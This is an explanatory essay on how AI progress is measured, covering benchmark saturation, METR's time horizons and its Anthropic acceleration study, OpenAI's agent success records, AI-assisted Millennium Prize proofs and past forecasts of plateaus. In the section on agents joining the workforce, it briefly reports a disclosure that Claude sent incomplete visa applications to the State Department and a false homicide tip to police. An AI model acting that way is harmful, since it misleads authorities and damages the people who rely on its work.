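Within a year or two, models often go from solving almost none of a benchmark's problems to solving so many that the benchmark is no longer useful. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems.

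In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 percent of its problems. The corrected Tier 4 had 43 problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on it, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its release.

The two scores come from slightly different tests. If the answer key for the original Tier 4 had the same share of errors, even a perfect model would have scored only about 58 percent. Those errors could explain a ceiling on scores in 2025, but hardly a score of 5 percent. OpenAI also paid for the original problems and could see many of them, which is grounds for some suspicion. But Epoch AI withheld others, and a model could hardly score this high if it failed many of those.

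Such a jump doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. Here is what the index's formula predicts for two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 158:

| | Model at 150 | Model at 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about equally hard (slope 0.4) | 4% | 97% |
| Questions of very mixed difficulty (slope 0.1) | 31% | 71% |

Both rows describe the same 17-point gain. A newspaper that followed only the top row would report a breakthrough. A year later, it would report a plateau because the score had risen only from 97 to nearly 100 percent, even if the models had gained another 17 points.

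### METR's update of 20 November 2026

To address METR's shortage of hard tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* reports their tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

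The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person roughly a working week. The two figures fit the older chart reasonably well. Going from GPT-5's 3.6 hours to a 40-hour week takes about three and a half doublings, and Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5, so each doubling took about 3.7 months.

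The new doubling time of 3.6 months is about 20 days longer than the 89 days METR reported in January, but that difference is weak evidence of a slowdown. In January, changing the tasks had moved METR's estimate by about as much for the same models. The new rate is still about tenfold a year, so the slower pace that *METR Time Horizons* expected had not clearly arrived.

The method now relies on estimates even more than it did in January. Faisal reports that METR estimated most of the human times in the new collection, because few people will spend weeks on a test task while someone times them. If METR estimates 80 hours for a job that would take 40, a model that finishes it looks twice as capable as it is.

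The models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations for its research, but the staff who scored the results found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

Even here the newest models had improved. A year earlier METR had rated models' designs "clearly below the bar", but it now rated those of Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the report that no design was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar and still not be worth running. Either way, the gain is considerable for one year. But it covers only one kind of task, which staff rate by opinion, so nobody can fit a doubling time to it. Matt Putz of METR told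 MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Much of a research leader's work resembles choosing a good evaluation. A junior researcher can spend a week writing flawless code for an experiment, but the week is wasted if the experiment can't distinguish between two explanations. So someone can accept the whole time-horizon chart and still think models lack judgment. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and welcomed the attempt to test them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes similarly uneven results on its staff's own tasks, and Naam argues that the chart greatly overstates the jobs AI can do in real research.

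### METR's investigation of Anthropic

On 5 November, two weeks before that update, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. For the study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on training, computation and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 people.

Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the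 true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that training computation had not started growing faster. Its best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. People still ran the research, and CNA reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

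The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR's trial with programmers showed how wrong such estimates can be. Even if it were right, research could be going only about twice as fast. Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day project working and the other five waiting for experiments to run. If AI cuts her five days of work to less than half a day, the project still takes almost five and a half days, which is 1.8 times as fast.

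Anthropic had promised to take specific security measures by the time AI compressed two years of progress into one. In August the company said it did not believe it had reached that point. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks, based on her reading of the report, that Anthropic already has.

#### The redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the roughly 100-page report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR could publish its conclusions freely and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgment far more than is ideal, according to the German translation in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the redactions cover most of the reasoning behind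 the 80 percent figure.

An outsider therefore has more reason to trust the acceleration than the explanation of its cause. METR's public report gives the range for the 1.9 figure, and anyone can compare Anthropic's released models with the trend. The 80 percent figure is the opinion of well-informed people who can't show their evidence. Mowshowitz reports that they didn't expect this result and thought a large acceleration would be surprising, which counts in their favour. But METR's researchers disagreed with each other, and much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

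### Other explanations

METR itself raises one of the best objections, which is that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, so some of its later speed was catching up. For example, if the industry's best model gains 15 points every year, a company that gains 10 points one year and 20 the next has doubled its pace, but it has only recovered the 5 points it fell behind in the first year.

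The public ECI fits the catching-up explanation quite well, because the best score across all companies has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, with no obvious change in late 2025. Marcus noted that even Mythos was not far off that trend. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a case for steady progress with one jump at Mythos, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. He may be right, but only Anthropic and METR have tested those models. If he is right, the public index should start rising clearly faster than 15 points a year as Anthropic releases models this good. If it doesn't, catching up will look like the better explanation. Catching up can't explain much further growth, though, because a company that already has some of the best models has nobody left to catch up with.

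The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggest increased spending as another possible explanation. METR's finding about training computation does not rule this out, because companies also spend more on practice tasks, experiments and researchers. But spending that grows at a constant rate would produce a constant pace of progress, at least on a logarithmic scale. Spending could therefore explain an acceleration only if some kind of spending started to grow faster in late 2025.

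Spending on AI agents is an obvious candidate. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up 62 percent in a month. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than many researchers earn. If Anthropic's researchers spend similar sums, "AI is speeding up research" and "the company is spending more on research" partly overlap as explanations, but they lead to different forecasts. AI's help keeps growing as models improve, while any growth that comes from higher spending stops when the company can no longer afford to spend more.

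Timing is another weak point. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not have kept it going for a year. If the pace has been fairly constant since October 2025, AI's help must have grown about as fast as the other causes faded. That is possible, but METR's public evidence doesn't explain the coincidence.

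METR also warns that it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown less than models' real-world effects. But the index favours tasks that a computer can check, so twice the progress on the index may mean much less than twice the progress in judgment.

Marcus attributes many of the recent gains more to tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers, than to larger models. If he is right, the charts show that AI systems are improving, but not that scaling is the reason. METR's findings at Anthropic give him some support, since research sped up while training computation grew no faster than before. But scaling could still matter a great deal, because the models that helped with the research came from large training runs.

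### Why people read the same chart differently

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes readers studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is tapering off or accelerating, or simply that it confirms what they already believed. The chart makes this easy because its vertical axis is logarithmic, so each step up doubles the length of job. Imagine that the best model's horizon goes from one hour to eight over three years, and that the insurance firm can give it more of its 100 routine tasks each year:

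| | Longest job | Doublings that year | Hours gained | Tasks it can do at the firm | Tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | | | 40 | |
| Year 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 4 hours | 1 | 2 | 70 | 10 |
| Year 3 | 8 hours | 1 | 4 | 75 | 5 |

People can read the same data correctly and still disagree about whether progress has slowed. The trend is a straight line on METR's chart, so a forecaster would call progress steady. Someone who counts hours would say progress doubles every year. The firm's manager finds half as many new tasks the model can do each year as the year before, because most of the firm's routine tasks are short and the model could already do them. An investor might also see diminishing returns if each model cost four times as much to train as the last and only doubled the length of job it could do.

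Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of these units is the right one. Telling whether AI is speeding up or stalling would require a scale on which each point always means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and nobody has such a scale. His argument also applies to the index. METR's 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained nearly twice as many points a year, but the points gained in 2026 are higher on the scale than those gained in 2024, and each might represent more or less improvement.

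Some comparisons of speed need only a scale that ranks models in the right order. If one company took a year to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5 and another took six months, the second was faster whatever the units. This doesn't help with the best models, because nobody has reached their level before. A complete stop would also be recognisable without choosing a unit, because new models would no longer do anything that old ones could not. That did not happen in 2026. A partial slowdown is harder to settle, and people who claim one should say what they are measuring.

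## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A model that scores twice as well on tests does not necessarily help twice as much at work. One reason is that training and testing both favour tasks where success can be checked quickly and reliably.

### Why scores can outrun usefulness

Suppose the programmer at the insurance firm wants a model to fix a bug that makes some premiums a few cents too high, and also to decide which part of the old program to replace first. Tests can show within a minute whether the bug is gone, so an AI developer could have a model attempt thousands of such repairs overnight and reinforce the attempts that pass. Nobody will know for a year or two whether the right part was replaced first, and the programmer's colleagues may still disagree then. A model therefore gets very little practice at that kind of decision. Benchmark makers also have trouble scoring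 such decisions, so they usually test models on bug fixes instead.

Scores can then rise faster than usefulness even if nobody trains on the test questions. In this invented case, a model improves a lot at tasks a machine can check and a little at everything else:

| | Last year | This year | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks a machine can check | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| Success on tasks that are hard to judge | 40% | 48% | 8 |
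| Score on a benchmark that is 90% checkable | 40% | 77% | 37 |
| Success in a job that is 30% checkable | 40% | 58% | 18 |

An employer would notice a gain of 18 points, but one who had expected 37 would be disappointed.

This is also the usual explanation for jaggedness, where a model excels at some tasks and fails at others that seem no harder. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people. Goals can change halfway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. Most benchmarks leave all of this out.

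In The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses the race to build an aeroplane to illustrate the value of quick feedback. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, so they could learn from cheap failures on the ground.

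The timing of recent progress fits this explanation, since the speed-up Epoch AI found in benchmark scores came when developers began using much more reinforcement learning. But they also began spending more computation on each answer, so the timing alone can't show which change mattered more.

Models can improve at some tasks even when a program can't check the results. Pretraining teaches many skills without automatic grading, such as translation, and developers can pay people to grade other work. Practice at code might also make a model reason more carefully about other things. Sutskever doubts that much of that benefit carries over, and records of real work can help show whether he is right.

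### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI's researchers give agents real work all day, and the company has begun publishing how often the agents finish it without help. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, released on 18 November, OpenAI estimates that in October the agents finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

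In its September report, OpenAI said that an AI classifier had judged whether the agents succeeded and that task lengths were also estimates. The charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably made the agents look better, since they get the least practice at work that is hard to judge. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

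In another way the measure is strict, because an agent that needs even one correction during an eight-hour job doesn't count as having finished it alone. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. Including those tasks therefore more than doubles the number that agents finished.

Success varied enormously with the kind of work. The figures below cover 1 August to 18 October, and some of the categories are broader than others. They combine OpenAI's own summary with further details from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

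| Kind of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Verifiability explains this list only partly. Engineers can test code, yet agents did worst at one kind of it. They did quite well at communication, which no program can reliably grade. One possible reason is that the code has to fit into a large existing system, which also caused difficulty for AI in METR's first trial with programmers. The classifier may also be more likely to pass a message than a program, because a dull summary of an experiment looks acceptable, while a server crash is an obvious failure.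 Watching a training run can take a person hours just because the run is slow.

The 29 percent for building environments is relevant to the future of scaling because these environments contain the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. In early autumn, agents still needed help with most of the work of building them.

#### Did the agents improve, or did the tasks change?

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they hand over to agents since March. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose agents always finish 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, and never improve:

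| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Finished, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5 | 95 | 23 |
| October | 43 | 57 | 46 |

The success rate doubles even though the agents are the same. There are signs of a similar shift at OpenAI. Between January and August, the use of agents there grew notably for technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the earlier table. But the shift would have to be very large to explain the whole rise.

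People also gave agents more ambitious tasks, which would push the success rate down. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's researchers were also giving agents harder work within each range of task lengths, the agents improved by more than the published figures suggest. Some real improvement therefore seems very likely, but the rise from 23 to 46 percent doesn't show how large it was.

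#### Useful without being independent

An agent that fails at half of its tasks can still be valuable to someone who checks its work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred working with OpenAI's newest model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. iXBT describes a survey of 101 research staff in which the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team for three months to keep their agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the exact percentage means little, but the answers suggest that the agents help them.

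The agents contributed less to deciding what to try. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher's main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. METR similarly found that models write code much better than they design evaluations. However, one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

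### Naam's comparison with the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress mislead people about both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. He gets about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini Argon, though that chart covers only a single period.

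He compares these figures with a rule of thumb that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly double a model's 80 percent time horizon on METR's tasks. The rule gives horizons of about nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and about six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by more than a hundredfold.

Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This makes the comparison with a benchmark fair, because benchmark makers try to avoid such problems. The unadjusted figure is more useful to a company that wants to know how much agents will help, because its own managers will also make ambiguous requests.

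#### Whose time are they measuring?

METR's task lengths are roughly the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular subject might be up to ten times faster. An OpenAI researcher who asks for a change to a program she wrote last month is that kind of expert. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone like her while METR's assume a newcomer, part of the gap comes from using two different clocks:

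| | Naam's gap | If experts are 3 times as fast | If experts are 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33 | 11 | 3.3 |
| Google | 41 | 14 | 4.1 |

Naam knows about this difference and replies that his gaps are far more than tenfold. He is right that even the largest correction doesn't remove them, but it would reduce a 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, it grows 3.3-fold in about six months and 33-fold in a year and a half. AI's performance on real work would then trail its benchmark results by somewhere between those times, provided both improve at the same rate.

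The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, on Windows on Theory, that benchmark gains might carry over to real work. He is sure that models do considerably worse on real work than on benchmarks, a gap described as a "messiness tax", but he isn't convinced that the gap grows. If agents could always handle real tasks one-tenth as long as the benchmark tasks they can handle, the length of both would double equally often. Naam disagrees because he finds that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time, grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted.

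#### The choice of an 80 percent bar

How fast agents are improving depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. METR's formula needs only two points to draw a curve. Treating OpenAI's two ranges as tasks of three and six hours gives these rough horizons:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

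The lower row is uncertain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either range. Its result is close to Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, since he adjusted his figure. A benchmark horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown almost fourfold over the same period. The gap therefore widened about threefold at 80 percent success but by about half at 50 percent.

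The gap is also smaller at the lower bar of 50 percent success. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is roughly 17 times OpenAI's 2.4 hours. If experts are several times as fast as METR's typical programmer, most of that difference could disappear.

The two rows grow at different speeds because agents apparently got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. That makes sense if researchers test agents on a mix of tasks, including some that agents do well at almost any length and others that they do badly even when the tasks are short. An engineer who needs serving code cares more about the 25 percent than about any time horizon.

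Someone who wants to leave agents unsupervised should require a success rate of at least 80 percent, and by that standard Naam's scepticism holds up well. A researcher who checks every result can benefit from an agent that succeeds only half the time, as long as checking is quick. Naam has good evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do unaided in real research. His evidence that the gap will keep growing is weaker, because it depends on the success rate required, a changing mix of tasks and a few months of data.

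### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

If AI improves fastest where machines can check the result, it should perform best in mathematics. That autumn, AI systems produced proofs for two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or could reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which gives a proof that the speed can become infinite. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, and its core spins faster as it shrinks. The Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof, in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

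The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model on all six open Millennium Prize problems. Up to 10,000 agents ran at once, and they worked for about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, can check every step of an argument against basic axioms. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative,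 which uses it to formalise mathematics, certified the result the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checkers on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

The two results have had different kinds of checking:

| | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
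|---|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | OpenAI ran a Lean check and published the files | Two outside groups confirmed it with several checkers |
| Does the code state the right problem? | OpenAI says it matches two of the four official versions | The same two groups certified the statement |
| Who describes the AI's part? | OpenAI | Alpöge |

In September, Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that independent mathematicians still had to examine OpenAI's proof, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) already treated the problem as solved. The outside check of the Riemann proof is very strong because programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. But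 no person can read the proof's 17 million lines, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without yet understanding why the argument works. The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

Lean can't show who had the ideas behind a proof. Alpöge writes that he guided Claude to a promising simplified case, and that it then far outpaced him near the end. Anthropic's coming share sale is a reason to treat his praise of Claude with some caution. The Navier–Stokes proof raises a similar question. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems using Codex and Claude, and Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions. The Pioneer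 reports that OpenAI denied seeing their work before its release but couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. If it did, the proof is still valid but is weaker evidence of what the model could find on its own.

Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, describes more than 350 mathematical findings that OpenAI released on 6 October. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University thought one of them would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. Some of the papers later had to be corrected or withdrawn.

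#### How far this skill might spread

A checker also helps after training, when a model is working on a problem. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. Among 10,000 attempts at a proof, about ten will be right, and a program can find them. A company that asks for 10,000 marketing plans with the same odds also gets about ten good ones, but it has no quick way to identify them. Extra computation therefore helps much more in mathematics than in marketing, even with the same model.

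Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods to spread to "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. OpenAI's records suggest that AI research is harder to test than it sounds. A promising change to a training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks on expensive chips. But the records end in October, and agents may improve quickly at the parts of research that give a clear result.

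Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the opposite possibility, that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planners can't hold the same wedding 10,000 times and keep the best one. A model might not need repeated attempts if it has learned enough from written accounts of other weddings, but the proofs provide little evidence about whether it can learn that much from them.

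### Markets against capability charts

The commentator Richard Hanania would rather look at markets than at any of these charts. He cites Naam's comparison as a reason to think the charts can mislead, arguing against a critic who extrapolates from them to predict dramatic change soon.

Market indicators have an advantage over benchmarks. A customer who pays for an agent has to consider what a test leaves out, including the time her staff spend correcting it. Investors also lose money if they believe an inflated forecast, whereas there is usually no penalty for posting an inflated chart.

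The usual reply is that markets and adoption lag behind capability. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven, even though active users had grown more than fivefold in six months. A company's profits for 2026 therefore mostly reflect older models, or none at all.

That reply works well against arguments from profits or productivity figures but poorly against arguments from share prices, because an investor who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 can buy shares before any office changes. Still, share prices don't clearly support Hanania. Investors have valued AI companies very highly and paid for enormous data centres, which is consistent with AI being a very profitable normal technology or something much bigger. Investors also lack some of the best evidence, and Naam himself calls Anthropic's redactions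 of METR's report irresponsible.

In OpenAI's records, agents finish only a quarter of the serving code they attempt. Slow adoption can't explain this, because the company's researchers already use agents constantly. The low rate supports Hanania's doubts about the charts, but the same researchers would give up 40 percent of their team to keep the agents, which makes it harder to call the technology normal. Most other employers will probably see lower success rates at first, since few have staff who write code for a living and helped build the agents they use.

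## How past forecasts of plateaus and of rapid progress turned out

Hanania and his critic disagree about which evidence is the better guide to the future of AI. Some past forecasts are now old enough to check. Forecasts of plateaus and forecasts of rapid progress have both sometimes been badly wrong, and some of the most famous forecasts are too vague to be judged right or wrong.

### Three reports of a plateau

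In March 2022, when GPT-3 was the most famous language model, Gary Marcus gave doubters their best-known phrase with the Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which is different from comprehension, and that they might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had for computer chips. He also cited research in which the benefits of scale had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, the model continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die.

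About a year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which a reader of Marcus's blog has cited as a significant advance over GPT-3. It was plainly better at reasoning and common sense, two abilities for which Marcus had thought scaling was becoming less effective. If he meant that larger models would soon stop getting noticeably better, he was wrong.

The essay was right about other things. Prediction error is a poor guide to ability, and language models still make mistakes that no careful person would. Marcus also wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, meaning ordinary programs that follow explicit rules. He cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely rule-based system beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Today's agents constantly write and run rule-based programs, and mathematicians trust the Riemann proof because a rule-based checker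 accepted it. Marcus deserves some credit for that, although neural networks handle far more of each task themselves than he expected.

The next reports of a plateau came in November 2024, when The Information and Bloomberg wrote that new models were falling short of their makers' expectations. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, collected similar remarks from people with no reason to understate AI's progress. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reminded an audience that scaling laws are not physical laws.

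These reports were probably right about pretraining. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. This is a very uncertain guess, because companies no longer disclose such figures. Pretraining did still improve, however. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has since published how its pretraining perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved over time.

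Some people concluded in November 2024 that AI progress was slowing, but Epoch AI later found that its index of AI capabilities had started rising nearly twice as fast that April. Developers had found other ways to use their computation, and the news reports were mostly about the older method.

Newport made the same inference more carefully in August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out, when more than 4,000 ChatGPT users had signed a petition to get an older model back. He argued that companies had turned to post-training, the later stages of training, and that this could improve their products incrementally but not produce the large leaps their chief executives were promising. Wilkins was less cautious in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, writing that progress was "slowing down to a crawl".

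Newport was right that the industry had changed its method and that the new gains would be more focused. They have been largest in mathematics and code. But he underestimated how much post-training could do. Within six months, METR's best estimate of the longest time horizon had more than tripled, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen from almost nothing to over 40 percent.

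Marcus had come closer in February 2025, when he thought that longer reasoning would help for a while in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, but would work less well in the open-ended real world. This fairly describes the following 21 months, except that he expected the gains in mathematics to be far smaller than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

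### Agents in the workforce and machine-written code

Optimists have been making forecasts with specific dates for at least as long. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote in his Nautilus essay that no radiologist had lost a job to it. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Few people would say this happened, since the best agents of 2025 failed at many simple tasks.

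In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Coding agents did catch on. The AI Futures Project notes that by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Agents for everyday errands struggled to find users. Outside software, it is hard to find companies whose output changed materially in 2025, and the share of firms in McKinsey's survey that reported any effect on earnings did not rise the following year. Altman was therefore right about programmers and wrong about most companies, though his forecast is not a definite miss because he wrote only that this "might" happen.

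People still doubt that AI agents can work as colleagues. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news page on a site that tracks AI predictions, lists a disclosure by Anthropic under Altman's forecast. According to the page, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent incomplete visa applications to the State Department and a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, which would probably get a human employee fired.

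In March 2025 Dario Amodei made a bolder forecast. He expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, though people would still specify what the programs should do. In 2026 Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. So Amodei missed both deadlines even at his own company, which had better models and keener users than almost anyone, though a sceptic who had predicted 20 percent would have been much further off.

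His forecast was also about the share of code written by AI, which matters less than it sounds. Suppose the programmer at the insurance firm writes 1,000 lines of code a month, and then an agent starts adding 4,000 more. AI now writes 80 percent of the code, but she still writes as much as before. The firm may not release much more software either, as Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data suggest.

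### The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' own grades

Most forecasters never go back to check whether their forecasts were right. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, is an exception. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might develop. In its scenario, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, coding agents then speed up AI research, and AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

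Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* to mean that the group thought this would probably have happened by 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less, which makes 2027 the most likely year but still leaves an 80 percent chance that it will be another. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Adding details makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole.

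In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's claims about 2025. For each number it asked how fast the world was moving compared with the story, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Here are some of the results:

| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
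| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

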